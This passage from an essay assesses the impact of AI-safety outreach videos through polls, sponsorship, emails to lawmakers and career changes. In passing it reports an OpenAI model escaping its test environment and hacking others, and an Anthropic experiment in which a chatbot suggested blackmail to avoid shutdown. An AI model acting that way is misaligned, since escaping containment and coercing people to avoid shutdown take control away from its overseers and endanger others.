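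Seismic also surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. According to a secondhand account, public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This could be true even though more Americans name AI as a possible cause of extinction, because the polls cover different countries and ask different questions. Still, the reported drop should make funders hesitate to treat rising awareness as rising concern.

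A randomized trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026 supports Seismic's ranking. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

These results are about which subject moves an average person most, so they matter more to a mass campaign than to someone like Miles, who hopes to interest a few future researchers. They also don't mean a campaign has to leave out extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. Men and women on both sides of politics responded well to a message that began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped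 its test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophes.

### Stories, arguments and caveats

AI in Context's first film instead went straight to a scenario of the future. Matt Reardon criticized it mainly for telling this story without making an argument, and thought the MechaHitler film did better. If he is right, viewers may remember how the scenario ends without being able to explain why anyone should expect it. When 80,000 Hours announced the third film, the channel's team wrote that the first two had addressed its central message only indirectly, and that it wanted to go through the whole argument at least once.

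A commenter on Messinger's retrospective thought the AI 2027 film lacked important caveats. The commenter said the scenario depends on its authors' guesses, and critics had argued that the forecasting model's assumptions largely determined its results. The forecast also relies heavily on a disputed graph from the evaluation group METR that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The commenter also thought the film overstated how much experts agree. In one 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to human-level general intelligence.

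That survey is old for such a fast-moving field, so it is now weak evidence against the scenario. The complaint about caveats doesn't depend on the survey. Even if a forecast turns out to be right, viewers can't judge how much to trust it unless they know how much of it is guesswork.

One argument for stories is that people watch them, which was 80,000 Hours' original reason for choosing one. Some experimental evidence also suggests that stories affect attitudes. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, on science funding and satellite cybersecurity, with about 1,900 participants in total. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under a particular policy future. Others read an expert's short scenario on the same topic or wrote with the system about something unrelated.

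The personal stories made the risks feel closer than the expert's scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Their effect on policy attitudes was less consistent: compared with unrelated writing, it was 0.67 standard deviations for satellites but a statistically insignificant 0.10 for science funding. So a story can make a danger feel real without changing what people want done about it. A film would probably have less effect than these stories, because every viewer sees the same film rather than a story they helped to write about their own life.

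Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, has gone further toward drama. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, he made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He has since moved toward stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because he thinks storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion."

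The new title had a basis in the research, but it showed the most alarming detail to everyone who saw the thumbnail, including people who never clicked and so never learned that this was an experiment. Retitling a video can multiply its audience and still leave more people with a false impression, and view counts would measure only the change in audience.

### Sponsors and trust

Sponsorship also makes it less clear whether the person on screen believes the message. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode for ControlAI despite his own doubts, answered that he wants viewers to encounter a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is a reasonable defense of his output as a whole, but someone who sees only the SciShow episode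 doesn't get that variety.

A blogger at fromjason.xyz accuses Green of repeating arguments that help large AI companies, which the blogger says want regulation that would kill open-source competitors. In *Zebras all the way down*, the blogger also notes that Green's video *We've Lost Control of AI* quotes a well-known expert statement on AI risk but drops the word "extinction". The misquotation made the message milder than the one the experts had signed, even though the video has been accused of doom-mongering.

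The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder made a video about an offer she received, titled *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*. Worrall (2026) shared it in a post of the same name on the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That, with a picture of her refusing the money. Her case shows a risk for sponsors, because a creator who declines can tell the audience that the campaign is buying opinions.

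Industry allies already make that kind of charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers". The groups accuse these advocates of holding back American progress and of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, which took early investment from some of the movement's main donors. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed doomers' incendiary rhetoric for a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

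Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, replied that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many advocates were too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute pointed to supporters as politically far apart as Sanders and Steve Bannon, which makes it harder to dismiss the cause as a front for one company. Neither reply shows whether particular videos exaggerate.

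Groups linked to the AI industry also appear to pay influencers, mostly without disclosure. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell traced shortened links in posts on X to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks or other actions. He found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns and more than 80 influencers who were probably paid. Most of the articles they promoted favored the industry or opposed regulation, and some attacked "AI doomers". Only three articles took a cautious or pro-safety position.

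The evidence is mostly indirect, but one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, requires the creators it funds to disclose its support. The effect of disclosure on a video's persuasiveness is less clear. The Observatory found larger effects from outlets that people trusted, and its participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. Naming a sponsor may weaken the message if it lowers trust, but hiding the sponsor could hurt a creator much more if viewers found out later. A funder could measure the immediate effect by randomly showing viewers the same film with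 or without the disclosure.

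## Whether viewers act or change careers

Emails to lawmakers are among the easiest results of a video to count, because viewers usually send them through an online tool whose operator can keep a total. On May 30, 2025, a little-known YouTube channel called Siliconversations released a video devoted entirely to asking viewers to email their representatives about AI risk through a ControlAI tool that takes 17 seconds to use. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

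In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, Michaël Trazzi compares this with a film by Rational Animations and ControlAI. The film had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many, but Trazzi believes from talking to people at both organizations that it led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would be only about 0.14% of its views. Trazzi attributes the difference to how relentlessly Siliconversations made the request. The audiences may also have differed, since people who watch a small channel about AI risk are probably more committed than those who come across a polished animation.

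If each email came from a different viewer, 2.5% of viewers acted. Across all of ControlAI's campaigns, however, people sent more than five messages each on average. At that rate, about 375 people would have sent the 2,000 emails, or roughly 0.5% of views. ControlAI's average includes supporters who wrote repeatedly over a year, so the true share for this video is probably between the two figures.

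### Scoring videos by actions

Trazzi thinks viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if funders want people to act. Abramovitch had defended long videos partly by saying that funders are really trying to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to the government. By that standard, Trazzi argued, Siliconversations should top the ranking, but it wasn't even on the list. He suggested this formula instead:

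Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view

The three ratings are the ones Abramovitch uses for audience, message and agreement. Views multiplied by actions per view equals the number of actions, so the score is the number of actions adjusted for quality. A film with no call to action scores zero, however many people it persuades. An email counts as much as a career change unless the evaluator weights them differently.

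Trazzi then added two more factors, for how neglected a kind of video is and how original it is. His example of originality was *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film by Suzy Shepherd that he believed had cost less than $20,000. He expected it to change a viewer's mind more than another video about AI 2027 would.

He also warned that his formula might be shortsighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. Abramovitch thought people often need one to three years of engagement with effective altruism before they make a large career shift. Matt Brooks, a commenter on Abramovitch's analysis, argued that basically nobody acts because of any single video. He thought much of a short clip's value comes from getting YouTube or TikTok to show the viewer more on the same subject. The Siliconversations emails are a clear exception, although sending an email takes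 far less time than changing careers.

In *Stop chasing views*, the founder of Lens Academy, which offers introductory AI safety courses, also recommends that creators measure behavior by tracking how many people click a useful link each month. Putting a request to click at the start of a video may reduce total views but get a larger share of viewers to click, and the founder did not know which placement works better. Creators who pursue clicks alone may replace a difficult, valuable request with an easy one.

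The founder prefers asking people to take a course, on the theory that they are more likely to donate or sign letters after 25 hours of study than after one video. That would benefit Lens Academy, but it is also easy to test, because a course provider can count how many people arrive from a link and how many finish.

### ControlAI's emails and lawmakers

In March 2026, Andrea Miotti published ControlAI's results for December 2024 to January 2026. More than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used its tools to send lawmakers more than 160,000 messages. If all those people had come from ControlAI's 14 videos with established creators, the average would be about 2,100 people per video.

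That is an upper limit, because ControlAI was also recruiting people in other ways. Its work led to 18 media publications, and by spring 2026 its mailing list had more than 200,000 people. Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, has its own tool, MicroCommit, with more than 1,500 users. In its entry for MicroCommit, the group's *Our impact* reports 140,000 messages sent to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". That total probably overlaps with ControlAI's. The 2,000 emails from Siliconversations' viewers are little more than 1% of ControlAI's total.

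A count of emails in the weeks after the videos could also miss later effects. Someone who joined the mailing list after watching one might write to lawmakers several times over the next year. ControlAI could trace people to the video that brought them by giving each video its own link and recording which link each person first used. Trazzi asked ControlAI to share the traffic from each collaboration, but no such breakdown appears to be public.

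An email is also only a means of changing a lawmaker's position. The best estimate of how often that happens comes from lgonza (2026) and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, who acknowledge the conflict of interest. By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and people on the British part of the mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails. They attribute about 5 to 10 of the signatures directly to those emails, or one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

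Most of the other signatures came from meetings. About three ControlAI staff worked on briefing British parliamentarians, and nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Funding another person to hold briefings may therefore win more signatures in Britain than spending the same money on another video. But emails may also make politicians more willing to meet, and the estimate of direct effects doesn't include this.

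Letters can matter more in much larger numbers. The same assessment describes the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that got about 200,000 people to write to their members of parliament about climate change. A government climate bill followed 18 months after the launch. But the campaign also had a coalition of more than 100 organizations and a cause most politicians already recognized, so we can't attribute its success to letters alone.

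### How people came to work on AI safety

The evidence on career changes is mostly testimony, and Robert Miles has more of it than any other creator. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, though in the analysis Abramovitch wrote more cautiously that a few people had careers in the field at least partly because of him. Drew Spartz said that a large share of people in AI safety cite Miles as their way into the field.

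Trazzi has met quite a few people who discovered AI safety through his podcast, including some from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. These accounts are good evidence that videos sometimes affect careers, but nobody collected them in a way that would show how often this happens.

When Habryka recommended renewing Miles's grant in 2020, he wrote in EA Funds' grant report, as a rough guess, that it would not surprise him if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles's channel. Views of Miles's videos had risen about fivefold since the earlier grant, to more than 100,000 for most of them.

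He did not base this guess on a survey, and he was very uncertain how engaged the viewers were. The guess was also about people who had just learned of the subject, most of whom would never work on it. It is now six years old, and Miles had far less competition from other channels then, so the share of people who first hear of alignment through him could be much lower today, even if his audience has grown.

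The available surveys can't replace such guesses, because they don't show whether videos lead viewers to act or change careers. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named the organization as important for getting involved in effective altruism. The survey predates AI in Context and covers effective altruism, so it can't show whether a film led anyone into AI safety. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* compiles several other surveys. In one, most of the 61 respondents, all connected with an AI safety course, planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. In interviews with close to 100 researchers, the sort of people Miles hoped to interest, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, whether from him or anyone else.

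One survey did ask people where they first encountered the subject. Its announcement, *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, went to effective altruism and AI safety groups, and the organizers expected about 100 responses. With that many, they could have estimated the share of people who came from a source as large as Habryka's 15% to within about seven percentage points, which is too imprecise to measure the effect of one film.

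Applications to courses and fellowships are more promising evidence, because organizers can ask every applicant the same question soon after the event. BlueDot Impact asks applicants where they heard about its courses. Many answered only that they had come from LinkedIn, and staff disagreed about how to count those answers, so they sent a more specific question to applicants from the previous three months. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) reports that at least 32% of these applications came from BlueDot's ordinary paid advertising.

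If people are this vague about an advertisement they saw within the past few months, they will probably be less reliable about a video they watched five years ago. Miles may benefit from this unreliability, since a presenter's face is easier to remember than an article. BlueDot has also paid for videos to promote its courses, so it has a good reason to publish how many applicants name each video. Neither BlueDot nor the main AI safety fellowships appear to have published such figures.

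Asking people who already work in the field also introduces survivorship bias, because it misses people who watched the same videos and did nothing, or who tried to enter the field and gave up. The answers can show what share of today's researchers watched Miles, but a funder also needs to know how many viewers acted or changed careers because of his videos.

Most people also have several influences. Trazzi learned about AI 2027 through a podcast interview with two of its authors, then the written scenario, Spartz's video, the AI in Context film, and finally by editing clips of interviews. If he had changed careers afterward, crediting each of these with the change would have counted him five times, even though he might have made it without any one of them. A video can also bring someone into the field just a year earlier than they would otherwise have come, which is worth much less than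 a whole career.

### How many career changes would pay for a film

If a funder would pay $50,000 for one career change that would not have happened otherwise, the AI 2027 film would have to cause 3.2 of them to justify its cost of about $160,000. It had 8.9 million views by December 2025, so it would need one career change for every 2.8 million views. The MechaHitler film cost slightly more and reached fewer people, so it would need about 3.5, or one for every 780,000 views.

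The $50,000 is only an illustration, and the break-even number falls in proportion as the value of a career change rises. At $500,000 per career change, a one-in-three chance of causing one would be enough. More people than the break-even number would have to credit the film, because some of them would have entered the field anyway. At $50,000, if that were true of three in four, about 13 people would have to credit the AI 2027 film.

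No realistic survey of viewers could detect a rate this low. If the film were exactly breaking even and 80,000 Hours surveyed 100,000 viewers, there would be about a 96% chance that none of them had changed careers because of the film. To detect the effect, 80,000 Hours would have to survey people who had recently entered the field instead.

Surveys of new entrants to the field can identify a very successful film, but they can't distinguish a film that barely pays for itself from one that achieves nothing. If 1,000 people entered the field in a year and three did so because of a film, a survey of 300 of them would be expected to find about one of the three. If the film brought in 15% of them, the share Habryka imagined for Miles's channel, the survey would find about 45.

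Miles looks better under the same assumption. The fund's grants to him came to about $300,000, so they would need to have caused six career changes. Abramovitch heard of three without looking for them, and he asked only about 50 people. Each of the three may owe only part of their career to Miles, but there are probably others Abramovitch never met. If the cost is instead $1 million, which includes income Miles gave up, the number needed rises to 20, and the testimony is much less reassuring.

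### 80,000 Hours' search for a measure

80,000 Hours says its video program aims to prompt career changes, raise the status of certain ideas and motivate people to act. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it wrote that it had not yet decided which metrics to use for the program. Messinger wrote in December 2025 that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but was not sure what to ask them to do.

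Stien, who works at Animal Charity Evaluators, then asked what the team was evaluating for. She wrote that her field has many documentaries, and funders who want more of them, but no clear evidence that they help animals cost-effectively. Messinger replied in January 2026 that without a final measure, the team did not know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have clarity within one or two quarters.

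There has been no public answer since. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that a survey of 91 organizations had found about 181 new placements through its job board. For video, it gave only a view count and a recommendation from Hank Green. An 80,000 Hours hiring announcement in May mentioned views and a Webby award. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, wrote that the organization's headhunters had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. The same announcement listed evaluating the impact of podcast episodes as a possible project for one hire, but it reported no outcomes for AI in Context.

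80,000 Hours has not published how many people came to its website or applied for career advice because of the films. Total applications wouldn't show the films' effect, because they had already risen from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, before the channel existed, and a further rise could be a continuation of that trend. Website visits fell in 2025, which the organization attributes mainly to its cuts in advertising, so any traffic the films brought evidently didn't make up for those cuts. The organization could learn more by asking every applicant which of its videos they had watched and whether they had already planned to work on AI.

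### When success could do harm

All of this assumes that it is good for more people to join the field. Habryka worried about rapid growth and unprepared newcomers. In the 2020 report where he guessed at Miles's reach, he gave at least a 5% probability that growth was bad for AI alignment at that time.

A 5% risk can be significant. If growth did as much harm in the bad case as it did good otherwise, the risk would reduce the expected benefit by a tenth. The harm would have to be 19 times as large as the good to reduce the expected benefit to zero.

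Habryka supported the grant anyway, partly because he trusted Miles to introduce people to the field carefully. That trust made sense for one creator who regularly talked to researchers, but it is a weaker safeguard when a campaign sponsors more than a dozen videos by people who mostly work on other subjects.

There are some signs of the dilution he worried about. An 80,000 Hours survey of employers found that its job board was sending them more low-quality candidates than in 2024. The harm seems modest so far, since the employers' median satisfaction was still 8 out of 10 and the board supplied about a fifth of their top candidates. The figures cover only one job board, and nothing connects the weaker candidates with videos.

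It also matters which jobs viewers move into. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement of AI in Context asked why the organization still listed jobs developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who thinks such jobs make catastrophe more likely would count a viewer's move into one as a loss.

A successful film could also bring in more people than the field can help. In 2024, 80,000 Hours held 1,317 advising calls, about one for every seven applications, down from one for every three in 2020. It has since raised its standard for accepting applicants, and it says staffing is the main obstacle to its growth. Unless it hires more advisers, most of the extra people who apply after watching a film will not get a call.
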